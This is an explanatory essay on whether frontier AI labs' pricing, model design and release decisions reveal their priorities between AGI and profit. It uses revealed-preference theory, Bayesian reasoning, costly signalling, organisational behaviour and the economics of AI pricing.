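# Whether a frontier AI lab's product choices reveal its priorities: what the cost and design of high-compute models say about the pursuit of AGI

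## What do observers try to infer from a lab's products?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini. All three earn money from their models, and their leaders say they also want to develop very powerful AI and ensure that it turns out well. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each goal matters inside a company. The labs publish little about how they divide their computing power or what their executives argue over, but anyone can look up what a model costs and whether it is still on sale. So journalists, investors and critics often try to infer a lab's priorities from its products.

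The word "lab" is somewhat out of date. In a 2019 statement reprinted in the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI said it would license technology to Microsoft to pay for its computing, because building a product, the obvious alternative, "would mean changing our focus". It released ChatGPT three years later. By July 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a passage that Willison posted, thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were turning from research labs into something like regular product companies. Part of his evidence that they had earlier been indifferent to products was that OpenAI had taken six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone and eight for Android. OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), now give much the same history in *Built for broad benefit*: a first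 phase of research, a second in which "we became a product company", and a third, just beginning, in which the main task is to make advanced AI cheap and plentiful.

### Stated aims and the meaning of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter states that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because the definition requires autonomy, a system that only assists workers would not qualify. Altman and Pachocki list three current goals under the same mission: an AI system that automates AI research, faster economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The last sounds a lot like a consumer product, so it is risky to treat any consumer product as a departure from the mission.

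Anthropic's founding documents use the term "advanced AI" instead of "AGI". Willison (2026) went through the company's incorporation papers and found that its purpose since soon after its start has been to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the filings for its November 2026 share sale add the hope of bringing people safely into an era of "transformative AI". Google DeepMind does use the term AGI, and expects it to be among the great transformations of history. It combines two older groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general AI. Google Brain began a year later with Google's products in mind, and its research now helps rank search results and place advertisements. A decision about a Gemini product may therefore reveal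 more about Google than about the researchers who trained the model.

Two companies that both use the term "AGI" may have different goals in mind. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that definitions vary, and contrasts OpenAI's single threshold with a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that sets out five levels, the lowest of them "Emerging". On a scale like that, AGI would not arrive on a single date.

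For some years, Microsoft, OpenAI's early backer, held commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a definition of AGI they could apply. By Willison's account, a 2023 agreement, whose terms The Information published a year later, said AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would check any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they signed terms under which payments no longer depend on technical progress, which Willison takes as the end of the clause. While the $100 billion test stood, it made little sense to ask, in the contract's terms, whether OpenAI put AGI before profit, because the contract defined AGI by profit. Public argument about the company mostly relies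 on the charter's definition, under which AGI and profit can be separate goals.

### How a model is made, sold and made expensive

To train a language model, a company has computers process an enormous quantity of text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The computing this takes is called training compute, and the company uses it before customers have access to the model. The finished model then has to run each time someone asks a question, which takes inference compute, so the amount of inference compute grows with use.

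Software developers who connect their own programs to the model pay by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. The list price is the published rate, usually in dollars per million tokens, with one rate for the text the model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. Most other customers pay a flat subscription. In October 2025 ChatGPT cost $20 a month on one plan and $200 on another, and the cheaper plan allowed up to 50 low-resolution videos a month in Sora, OpenAI's video app, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* Such plans have limits because a subscriber who uses the service heavily pays no more than one who barely uses it.

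A high-compute model needs an unusually large amount of computing, and there are two ways to make one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), which announced what was then the company's largest chat model, describes both.

One way to use more compute is to make the model bigger. A model does a calculation for each token it reads or writes, using all of its parameters in some designs and a fraction in others. More parameters generally mean more arithmetic per token, more chips to hold the model in memory, and more expensive training. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4.5, but called it "very large and compute-intensive" and gave this as the reason it cost more than GPT-4o, the company's everyday model. GPT-4.5's list price was $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, compares this with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o and thinks the gap probably reflects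 the model's size.

The other way is to have the model compute for longer on each answer. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before it replies. The price per token can stay the same because the customer pays for many more tokens.

An observer who compares only list prices would notice high-compute models that charge more per token but miss those that use more tokens. Suppose a developer sends 2,000 tokens and gets 500 back. At Lockwood's figures, this costs 1.75 cents with GPT-4o and 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5. If a reasoning model charged GPT-4o's rates but wrote 10,000 tokens of working first, the same request would cost 16.75 cents, nearly ten times the GPT-4o bill.

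The two kinds of spending also produce different strengths. In the results that OpenAI published with GPT-4.5, the big model correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, against 15% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On problems from a mathematics competition, o3-mini scored 87.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%. OpenAI expected to combine the approaches, and had already called GPT-4.5 its last model without a chain of thought. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) attributed the change to the enormous cost of ever-larger models, a shortage of good training data and shrinking returns.

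### Goal, belief and allocation

People who read a lab's priorities from its products may be after any of three facts, and they don't always notice which.

Observers try to infer three things from a lab's products. The first is the company's goal, meaning what the people who control it would choose if they could not have everything, for example if building AGI safely meant giving up a large part of the profit. OpenAI's charter is a statement about goals. The second is belief, meaning how near those people think AGI is. Altman and Pachocki state a belief when they write that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. The third is allocation, meaning how the company divides computing when there is not enough for everything. The same chips, called GPUs, can be used to answer customers' questions or train the next model. When GPT-4.5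 came out, Altman said that OpenAI was "out of GPUs", and *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* noted that the shortage might determine whether developers could go on using the model. OpenAI wrote that it was weighing support for current abilities against building future models.

A product choice can bear on one of these and leave the others open. A company whose leaders want AGI above all but think it is fifteen years away must pay for chips and salaries until then, and a popular app is a sensible way to do it. Leaders who care only about money but think AGI is three years away might neglect their apps and put everything into research, since a machine that can do most paid work would be worth more than any app. Someone who inferred goals directly from products would mistake each company's goals for the other's. Inferring goals from allocation can mislead in a similar way. A lab that withdraws an expensive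 model in a month when chips are short has shown what it ranked lower that month, but a profit-seeker and an idealist might well have ranked things the same way.

Observers often infer a lab's beliefs directly from a product's design. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, included a router, a component that judges how much effort a question needs and sends it to a suitable model. The University of Edinburgh article *GPT-5*, published that month, suggested that the router might be an admission that language models could not get much better. The models have improved a great deal since, and even at the time the router was weak evidence of how much progress OpenAI expected, though it was decent evidence of how the company allocated its computing power. A company that expected rapid progress but was short of chips would also have built a router, to keep easy questions away from expensive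 models.

### The choices on view

Outsiders can see four kinds of choice. Price is the easiest to look up, and it includes who gets access first as well as the rate. Design covers a model's size, whether it reasons at length, and what it is for, such as office work, conversation or making videos. The third choice is whether to release a finished model or hold it back. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a small model by present standards, out of concern about its effect on society. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls that worry misplaced. The fourth is whether to discontinue a product or warn that it might be discontinued. OpenAI gave such a warning about GPT-4.5 on the day it released the model.

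Companies also explain such choices themselves. Altman concedes that some of what OpenAI does looks weird, including buying huge amounts of computing on relatively small revenue, and attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity. That may be the reason, but the purchases would make equal sense for a company that merely expected demand to soar.

Two opposite interpretations of OpenAI's products have received wide attention. WIRED's *With GPT-4.5, OpenAI Trips Over Its Own AGI Ambitions* (2025) argued that such an expensive model, with such slight gains, made sense for a company pursuing AGI but not as a way to earn money soon. Seven months later, Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to run much of the economy soon would not be chasing ad revenue with an app for AI-generated videos.

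WIRED's argument is mainly about OpenAI's goal and Newport's is mainly about what the company believes, so the two conflict less than they seem to and could both be right or both be wrong. A company can want AGI more than anything while privately doubting that it will come soon.

### Who needs to know

Regulators have to decide how far to rely on voluntary restraint. A government can leave more to the promises of a lab's leaders if they would slow down even when it reduced revenue, but otherwise it needs binding rules. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, and they admit that commercial and national competition is hard to escape. Official disclosures may not help regulators much. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus contains little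 about the risks to everyone else.

The problem is more acute for people judging a lab's safety promises. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether to count on this promise depends on the company's goal, since it would have to abandon a race it might still win, and on whether its leaders would believe a rival was that close. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition, including from Chinese open-source models, would lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their guardrails.

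Investors, who have money at stake, ask the same question. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected that some investors might discount the stock for that reason. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) raises nearly the opposite worry, that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the business plan as centered on AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing with $131 billion in hand.

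## When does a choice reveal a goal?

Economists have argued since the 1930s about how far choices show what people want. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to build the theory of consumers on choices alone, because an economist can see what a shopper buys but not how much pleasure it gives. If a shopper can afford either tea or coffee and buys tea, the shopper has revealed a preference for tea. The theory mainly requires consistency, so someone who bought tea when coffee was affordable must not buy coffee on another day when tea is still affordable. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this with older theory, which started from preferences and derived choices from them. Samuelson started from choices and treated preferences only as a formal way to represent them, with no reference to motive.

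People who infer a lab's aims from its products often use the phrase "revealed preference" to mean more than Samuelson did. In his strict sense, a lab that sells an expensive model has revealed only that it preferred selling the model to the alternatives. The argument over GPT-4.5 was about why the lab preferred to sell it. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the strict view behaviourism and defend its rival, mentalism, which treats preferences and beliefs as real but not directly observable, like electrons. Asking whether a lab's leaders put AGI before profit only makes sense if something like mentalism is true. On that view, every choice depends on the leaders' beliefs as well as their preferences.

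### What the chooser believed and could have done

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. Its defenders reasonably wanted economic theories to be testable, but wrongly concluded that economists must not mention states of mind. A driver who takes the long road because a map wrongly shows the short one closed has not revealed a preference for long drives. Similarly, a company might train a giant model because it believes customers will pay almost anything for it, or because it believes size is the shortest way to AGI, and the cost would be the same in either case.

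What a choice reveals depends as much on the lab's options as on its beliefs. A choice shows only a preference among the available options, and outsiders rarely know what those were. If engineers could have made a smaller copy of a big model that worked equally well, then selling the big one at a high price was strange and needs explaining. If they couldn't, charging a high price may have been the only way to sell the model at all.

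Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma to raise a further difficulty. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who stay silent because they follow a code behave exactly as if each cared about the other's sentence, so an observer would credit them with a concern they may not have. Similarly, a lab may run safety tests because the whole industry does, yet look from outside like one that values safety for its own sake. An observer could also make the opposite error and infer that racing labs want to race, when all of them might prefer to slow down but none trusts the others to do the same.

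So an observer has to learn the chooser's beliefs and available options from something other than the choice itself. Even a long record of choices may not supply them.

### Why a longer record does not settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that favouring the simplest explanation of an irrational agent's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer people's goals from their actions. In its model, the policy, π, lists what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, represents the goal by scoring each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if together they produce the agent's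 policy, that is, if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, which is far more than anyone knows about a company. Even then, every possible goal is consistent with π under some planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π whatever the goal fits all of them.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out that silly planner. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the goal together, and by this measure the silly explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the agent's only goal at each moment is to do exactly what it does. In a third, the agent wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. A programmer who had π could write any of these in a few more lines. An explanation that people would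 find reasonable also has to specify when the agent errs and by how much, which makes it longer. Worse, each reasonable explanation has a mirror image of about the same length, with both the goal and the planner reversed, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a goal from its opposite. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is short.

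A complete record of everything a lab has sold would fit a company that wants AGI and plans well, one that wants profit and expected big models to sell, or one that dreads AGI and is very bad at avoiding it. We rule out the last because we assume that the people who run a large company are roughly competent at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about goals and rationality that an observer cannot learn from behaviour alone.

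It may still be possible to infer a company's goals despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that make this possible. Some of these assumptions are quite safe to make about a company. Its managers keep accounts, its investors complain about losses, and it would be odd to suppose that it was indifferent to money. But a lab that wants AGI also needs money, so an observer can't tell from these assumptions alone whether it is pursuing AGI or only profit.

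The theorem does rule out settling a dispute by citing more product launches when the two sides start from different assumptions. Someone who thinks OpenAI's leaders are shrewd salespeople and someone who thinks they are visionaries with poor commercial instincts can each explain every new product. In principle, the same is true of internal emails, since writing an email is behaviour too. Emails help in practice because most of us assume that people writing privately to colleagues describe their reasons fairly honestly, and that seems a safer assumption than any about why a company chose a price.

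Knowing a lab's goals matters for predicting what it will do in situations nobody has seen. An observer who only wants to guess next year's prices can extrapolate from this year's. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, when the true goal is unknown, any course of action does at least half as badly as the worst possible mistake under some possible goal. A regulator who relies on the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safer rival is in roughly this position, because nobody has yet seen OpenAI carry out that promise.

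### How far one release should move an observer

Suppose an observer has settled on some assumptions. Probability theory then gives the size of the change in belief that a release justifies. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the release is under one hypothesis than under another:

odds after the release = odds before × P(release if AGI-first) ÷ P(release if profit-first)

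The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be AGI-first or profit-first. The lab then releases a model that is costly to run and hard to sell. The observer thinks an AGI-first lab would do this with a probability of 60% and a profit-first lab with 40%. This likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, so the observer's belief that the lab is AGI-first rises from 50% to 60%. A sceptic who started at 20% would rise only to 27%. To move an observer from 50% to 90%, the release would have to be nine times as likely from an AGI-first lab as from a profit-first one.

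On these numbers, the evidence does favour the AGI-first view, but only modestly. Commentators often make the mistake of asking only whether a release fits the story they favour. Even if an AGI-first lab were 95% likely to make a particular release, that release wouldn't help distinguish it from a profit-first lab that was equally likely to make it.

The 60% depends on normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the probability of behaviour given a goal is undefined until one says how likely each planner is. In the example, the observer might think that half of AGI-first labs believe size is the route to AGI and would release the costly model with 90% probability. The other half expect progress from other methods and would release it with 30% probability, so the average is 60%. Another observer might think that only one AGI-first lab in ten believes size is the route. The average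 then falls to 36%, below the 40% for a profit-first lab, and the same release becomes slight evidence against the AGI-first view. The two observers agree about what the lab did and what each goal means, and differ only about what a lab with that goal would have believed.

#### Several products from one strategy

If one costly release with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 takes belief to 60%, three such releases give a combined ratio of about 3.4 and take belief to 77%, but only if the releases are independent of each other once the goal is fixed. In a company they rarely are, because executives decide on a strategy, such as building very large models, and a series of products follows.

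Suppose an AGI-first lab adopts the strategy with 60% probability and a profit-first lab with 40%, and that every product is costly if the lab has adopted the strategy and none is if it hasn't. An observer who starts at even odds will be 60% confident that the lab is AGI-first after seeing one costly product. The next two add nothing, because the first already showed that the lab had adopted the strategy. If each product instead has a 90% chance of being costly under the strategy and a 10% chance without it, confidence rises to 58% after the first costly product and just under 60% after the third. Even a hundred would not raise it above 60%, because they can only make the observer certain of the strategy, which is only one and a half times as likely from an AGI-first lab. A choice made under a different strategy, by different people, or in a year when money was much tighter would be stronger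 evidence than another model from the same series.

Observers also tend to write about the products that fit their theories, and a lab that launches dozens of models and features in a year will launch a few that fit any given theory.

#### The bet that failed

Both hypotheses so far assume that the lab got roughly the product it wanted. But it might have trained a very large model hoping for a large improvement, been disappointed by the result, and released it anyway because it had already spent the training money and some customers might like the model. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point about revealed preference that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

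Suppose that before the release the observer assigns a 20% probability to a failed bet, 40% to an AGI-first lab that intended to release such a model, and 40% to a profit-first lab that intended the same. The probability of a costly, hard-to-sell release is 90% after a failed bet, 60% from the AGI-first lab and 40% from the profit-first lab, as before. After the release, the probabilities are 31% for the failed bet, 41% for the deliberate AGI-first release and 28% for the deliberate profit-first release. The probability of a deliberate AGI-first release has risen by about one percentage point, and that of a failed bet by eleven.

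Either kind of lab can make a bet that fails. If the observer splits the failed-bet share evenly between the two, the total belief that the lab is AGI-first is 57%, compared with 60% in the simpler calculation. The third hypothesis therefore weakens the already small evidence about goals but doesn't eliminate it. Evidence that the lab had expected far more from the model would be a reason to stop treating the release as a sign of its priorities.

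### Signals that cost something

Some choices deserve a likelihood ratio much larger than 1.5, and signalling theory, which developed partly in the study of war and diplomacy, helps identify them. The theory starts from the idea that cheap talk, meaning statements the sender loses nothing by making, is weak evidence. A profit-first company can announce that it puts humanity first as easily as a sincere one can, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to one. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* attributes this problem to private information, since only the sender knows its intentions and others know that it may have reason to misstate them.

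A costly signal is an act that shows intent because an actor without the intent would find it too expensive. The cost must be less than the act is worth to a sincere lab and more than it is worth to a pretender, so its absolute size matters less than people tend to think. Say that holding back a finished model loses a lab $100 million in sales. If a reputation for caution would bring a profit-first lab $150 million through easier hiring and friendlier regulators, it will hold the model back too, and observers will learn little. Holding back sets a sincere lab apart only if the reputation is worth less than $100 million to the profit-first lab.

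*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, applies this theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial harm, and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for an AI company, from Imbrie and colleagues |
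|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Releasing key information about a model's training data, performance and dangerous capabilities |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does afterwards | Investing in trusted hosting services and testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Committing to monitor incidents in real time |
| Reducible costs | At once, but later conduct can win some of it back | Publishing impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

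The definition fits tied-hands signals best, because a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender keeps its word. A sunk cost is evidence only because the sender was willing to pay it. By the time a lab releases an expensive model, it has already paid for the training, so the training cost isn't evidence of why it chose to release the model. Customers pay the list price, and a high price costs the seller only the sales it loses. A high-priced product may therefore be a poor example of a costly signal.

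#### GPT-4 and Claude

Imbrie and colleagues tested the idea on two releases from March 2023. With one of them, GPT-4, OpenAI published a system card, which described the model's risks and the company's work to reduce them. Researchers who wanted to understand the risks welcomed it. Imbrie and colleagues judged it less effective as a wider signal of commitment to safety, because OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch did the most to shape OpenAI's reputation, though nobody there had intended it as a message about safety. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model that its customers already used, but the launch alarmed other technology companies, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster.

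Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot until another company had released something similar. Imbrie and colleagues thought that giving up possible revenue made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and they classed the loss as an installment cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

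The classification is a little loose, because an installment cost, in Quek's sense, continues whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Anthropic could have stopped losing sales at any time by releasing the chatbot. More seriously, only the cost Anthropic expected when it decided counts as evidence. In 2022 nobody had seen a chatbot become a huge business, and the scale of ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than it now appears to have.

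Nor was the study written from a neutral distance. Toner was on OpenAI's board when it came out.

#### When the cost stops working

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a harder case: whether the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are pessimistic about sunk and installment costs as signals of restraint. An aggressive state gains more from its rivals' trust than a restrained one, because that trust gives it time to reach a dominant position, so it will accept any such cost that a restrained state would. Labs may be easier to tell apart, since a company that only wants money doesn't obviously gain more from public trust than an idealistic one. Two other difficulties they describe apply fairly well to companies.

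One is called power shift. A penalty that seems heavy today may seem trivial to an actor that AI has made much richer and stronger. A lab that breaks a promise now can lose customers, staff and political goodwill, but it might consider those losses worthwhile if it were about to build a machine that does most paid work.

The other is type shift. In most signalling models the sender's character stays fixed, but staff leave and the people who remain change their minds, so a sincere signal can become outdated. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment, a pledge to pause the development or release of new models if safety measures fell behind. Either the company's aims or its view of the circumstances had changed, or the pledge had never bound it tightly. The best available measure of how much the pledge constrained Anthropic is how severe the consequences of dropping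 it are for the company.

Patell and Guest don't dismiss cheap talk altogether. Officials who consistently stress the same goals for years provide some evidence, though noisy, of what their goals are. A public promise can also become more than cheap talk if enough people would punish a breach. OpenAI's charter may be an example, though staff, courts or governments would have to do the punishing, since few customers will have read it.

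*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) applies signalling theory to AI developers and treats a signal's meaning as something that emerges from how a community uses it. If investors and recruits come to see an expensive, unprofitable model as proof of devotion to AGI, a company that wants to attract them has a commercial reason to release one. Such a model therefore becomes weaker evidence of a company's aims as more people rely on it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, which is another reason not to apply estimates from diplomacy to AI companies.

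### A company is not one mind

The analysis so far has treated a lab as if it were a person with a goal. That leaves out what happens inside an organisation, as the political scientist Graham Allison showed in his work on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, first published in 1969. One can explain what the American and Soviet governments did as the plans of two rational actors, as the output of large organisations following their routines, or as the result of bargaining among officials who wanted different things. The three explanations rely on different evidence and often conflict.

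Companies often act out of routine. A lab that has released every large model it trained may release the next one without anyone seriously asking why. Such a lab resembles the agent Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which wants nothing and acts by rote. That seems absurd as a description of a person, but it fits some office procedures.

Bargaining is also ordinary in firms. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a firm is a coalition whose members never fully agree on its goals. They avoid open conflict partly by attending to different goals at different times, and partly by accepting results that are good enough for everyone. On this account, a lab that releases a costly research model in February and a video app in September may simply have given its researchers what they wanted first and its product team what it wanted later, though outsiders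 may think the lab's priorities changed.

Bargaining can even remove the consistency that Samuelson's scheme requires. For example, three groups might be deciding whether to sell a huge new model at a high price, sell a small, cheap copy of it, or sell nothing and use the chips to train the next model.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Train the next model | Sell the big model | Sell the small copy |
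| Product | Sell the big model | Sell the small copy | Train the next model |
| Finance | Sell the small copy | Train the next model | Sell the big model |

Each group has a sensible ranking. But two of the three would rather sell the big model than the small copy, two would rather sell the small copy than train the next model, and two would rather train the next model than sell the big one. These majority preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on which pair of options the groups discuss first. The company's choice then reveals no preference of its own, because it has none. Companies seldom vote like this, and a chief executive can break the deadlock. The decision then shows what the chief executive wanted, or perhaps only which group it seemed wisest to please at the time.

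People at OpenAI have disagreed about the company's aims and about who should set them. The New York Times reported that a group of researchers had asked the board to push Altman out, and left to found Anthropic after they failed (quoted in Willison, 2023). The newspaper also reported that Altman reprimanded Toner for her CSET study and wrote that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight, while Toner defended the study as an academic paper. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the company agreed to bring him back under a mostly new board.

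If a company's goal is what the people who control it would choose, then during those few days it was unclear whose choice would count as the company's goal.

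## What does a model's price say about its cost and purpose?

A high price doesn't prove that a model is expensive to run, because a company may charge a lot for a model that costs it little. Even when a model is expensive to run, the company may have ordinary commercial reasons for selling it. People who judge a lab by its prices usually infer a high running cost from the price, and then infer from that cost that the lab wanted something other than profit.

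### How a company arrives at a price

Most of the cost of serving a model goes to chips, data centers and electricity. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, explains why a model's output costs more than its input. The model can read all the tokens of a long document in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. For each token it writes, the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with a growing record of the conversation. Memory fast enough for this is scarce, and its speed limits how fast the model can write.

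A company can spread this expense by answering many customers at once, because one reading of the parameters serves them all. Suppose a group of chips costs $20 an hour and takes a hundredth of a second to read the parameters. With one customer, it writes 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour, at about $56 per million. With 50 customers sharing each reading, it writes 18 million tokens an hour, at $1.11 per million. The real saving is smaller because each customer's conversation also takes up memory. The cost per token therefore depends partly on how many people use the model, and a high price can raise that cost by driving customers away.

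Rolfes attributes the higher price of written text to physics rather than a choice about margin. Physics explains why writing costs more, but not the exact ratio. GPT-4.5's list price was twice as high for writing as for reading. In July 2026 the ratio was five for Claude Opus 4.8 and six for GPT-5.6 Sol. By December the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all cost exactly five times as much for writing as for reading. That shared ratio looks more like a market convention than an engineering result, because the models differ and don't all run on the same chips.

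Competition limits how much a company can charge above its costs. Watkins (2026) points out in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* that once customers can download an equally good model and run it themselves, no seller can charge much for that level of ability. Watkins cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell between nine-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But the newest abilities stay expensive. OpenAI's first reasoning model launched at $60 per million tokens, the same price as GPT-3 about three years earlier. Leading models therefore normally launch at a high price and then get much cheaper, regardless of their makers' goals.

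When chips are short, a company also has to consider other uses for them. If an hour of chip time costs $20 to provide but would earn $80 running another product, selling it for $50 is a mistake, even though the sale would be profitable. The other use might be research, so a lab that badly wants chips to train its next model has a reason to charge customers more. This is probably the most direct way that a lab's goals affect its prices. But outsiders can't easily infer the goal from the price, because a lab that could earn more by using the chips for another product would also charge more.

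Finally, companies use prices to shift demand to less busy times. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the rates for OpenAI's leading model, which came out in November 2026. Developers who can wait two hours for an answer pay 30% less than the standard rate, and those who can wait eight hours pay 40% less. Delays like these let a company do the work when its chips would otherwise be idle.

### One price, two unknowns

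Gross margin is the price minus the cost of serving, divided by the price. GPT-4.5 cost customers $150 per million output tokens. If serving those tokens cost OpenAI $120, its margin was 20%, and the model used a lot of OpenAI's chip capacity for little profit. If serving them cost $30, the margin was 80%, and the model was a very profitable luxury product. The price is the same either way, so an observer needs another source for the cost or the margin.

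Analysts often estimate what a model costs to serve. Rolfes puts the cost for a frontier model at $6 to $8 per million tokens written and uses the $7 midpoint to calculate margins. These range from 86% for Claude Mythos 5, priced at $50 per million, to minus 65% for Meta's Muse Spark, priced at $4.25. But Rolfes applies the same $7 to all seven models, so the margins differ only because the prices do. If Muse Spark costs Meta $2 per million tokens to serve, its margin is 53%. In late September 2026, OpenAI's price page listed GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model, at $0.50 per million tokens written. At a cost of $7, OpenAI would have lost $6.50 per million, so Luna is much more likely to be small and cheap to run.

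Rolfes acknowledges that a lower price can come from greater efficiency or a subsidy, and that nobody can tell which from a price list.

### Reasons to charge a great deal

Information costs a lot to produce but little to copy, so its cost is a poor guide to what a seller should charge. In *Versioning* (1998), the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian advised sellers to offer several versions and let customers sort themselves by what they would pay. A financial service might sell live share prices to traders and the same prices, twenty minutes late, to everyone else. AI fits this pattern only partly, because a lab pays a large training cost before the first sale but also pays to produce every answer.

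Suppose that 100 companies would pay $100 each for access to a model, that 1,000 individuals would pay $15 each, and that each customer costs $5 to serve. If the lab charges everyone $15, it earns $11,000 after serving costs. If it charges everyone $100, only the companies buy, and it earns $9,500. If it can charge the companies $100 and the individuals $15, it earns $19,500. But the companies would also rather pay $15, so the cheaper version has to be bad enough that they still choose the $100 one.

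Some manufacturers deliberately make a product worse so they can sell it as a cheaper version. *Damaged Goods* (1996), by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes an IBM printer that was the same as a more expensive model except that IBM had altered it to print at half the speed. Intel sold a cheaper version of its 486 processor with the part that did fast arithmetic switched off. Deneckere and McAfee showed that this can leave everyone better off, because people who couldn't afford the better version get something. Two products with very different prices can therefore cost the same to make, or the cheaper one can cost slightly more.

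AI companies sell versions as well. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint* gives the prices OpenAI announced in April 2026 as $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 and $180 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the Pro version used six times as much computation per billed token, the higher price only covered its costs, but if it used twice as much, most of the difference was margin. By November, according to TrustList, the marketplace OpenRouter was listing a Pro version of GPT-6.2 Astra at the same per-token rate as the ordinary one, though a Pro answer may still cost more if it takes more tokens.

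A high price can also persuade buyers that a product is good. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality* (1986), for new products that buyers can't judge until they have tried them. A high price loses the seller some customers. If a good product costs more to make than a poor one, each lost sale takes more profit from the seller of the poor product, who may therefore lose too much by charging the same high price. I doubt this matters much to software developers, who can test a model for a few cents.

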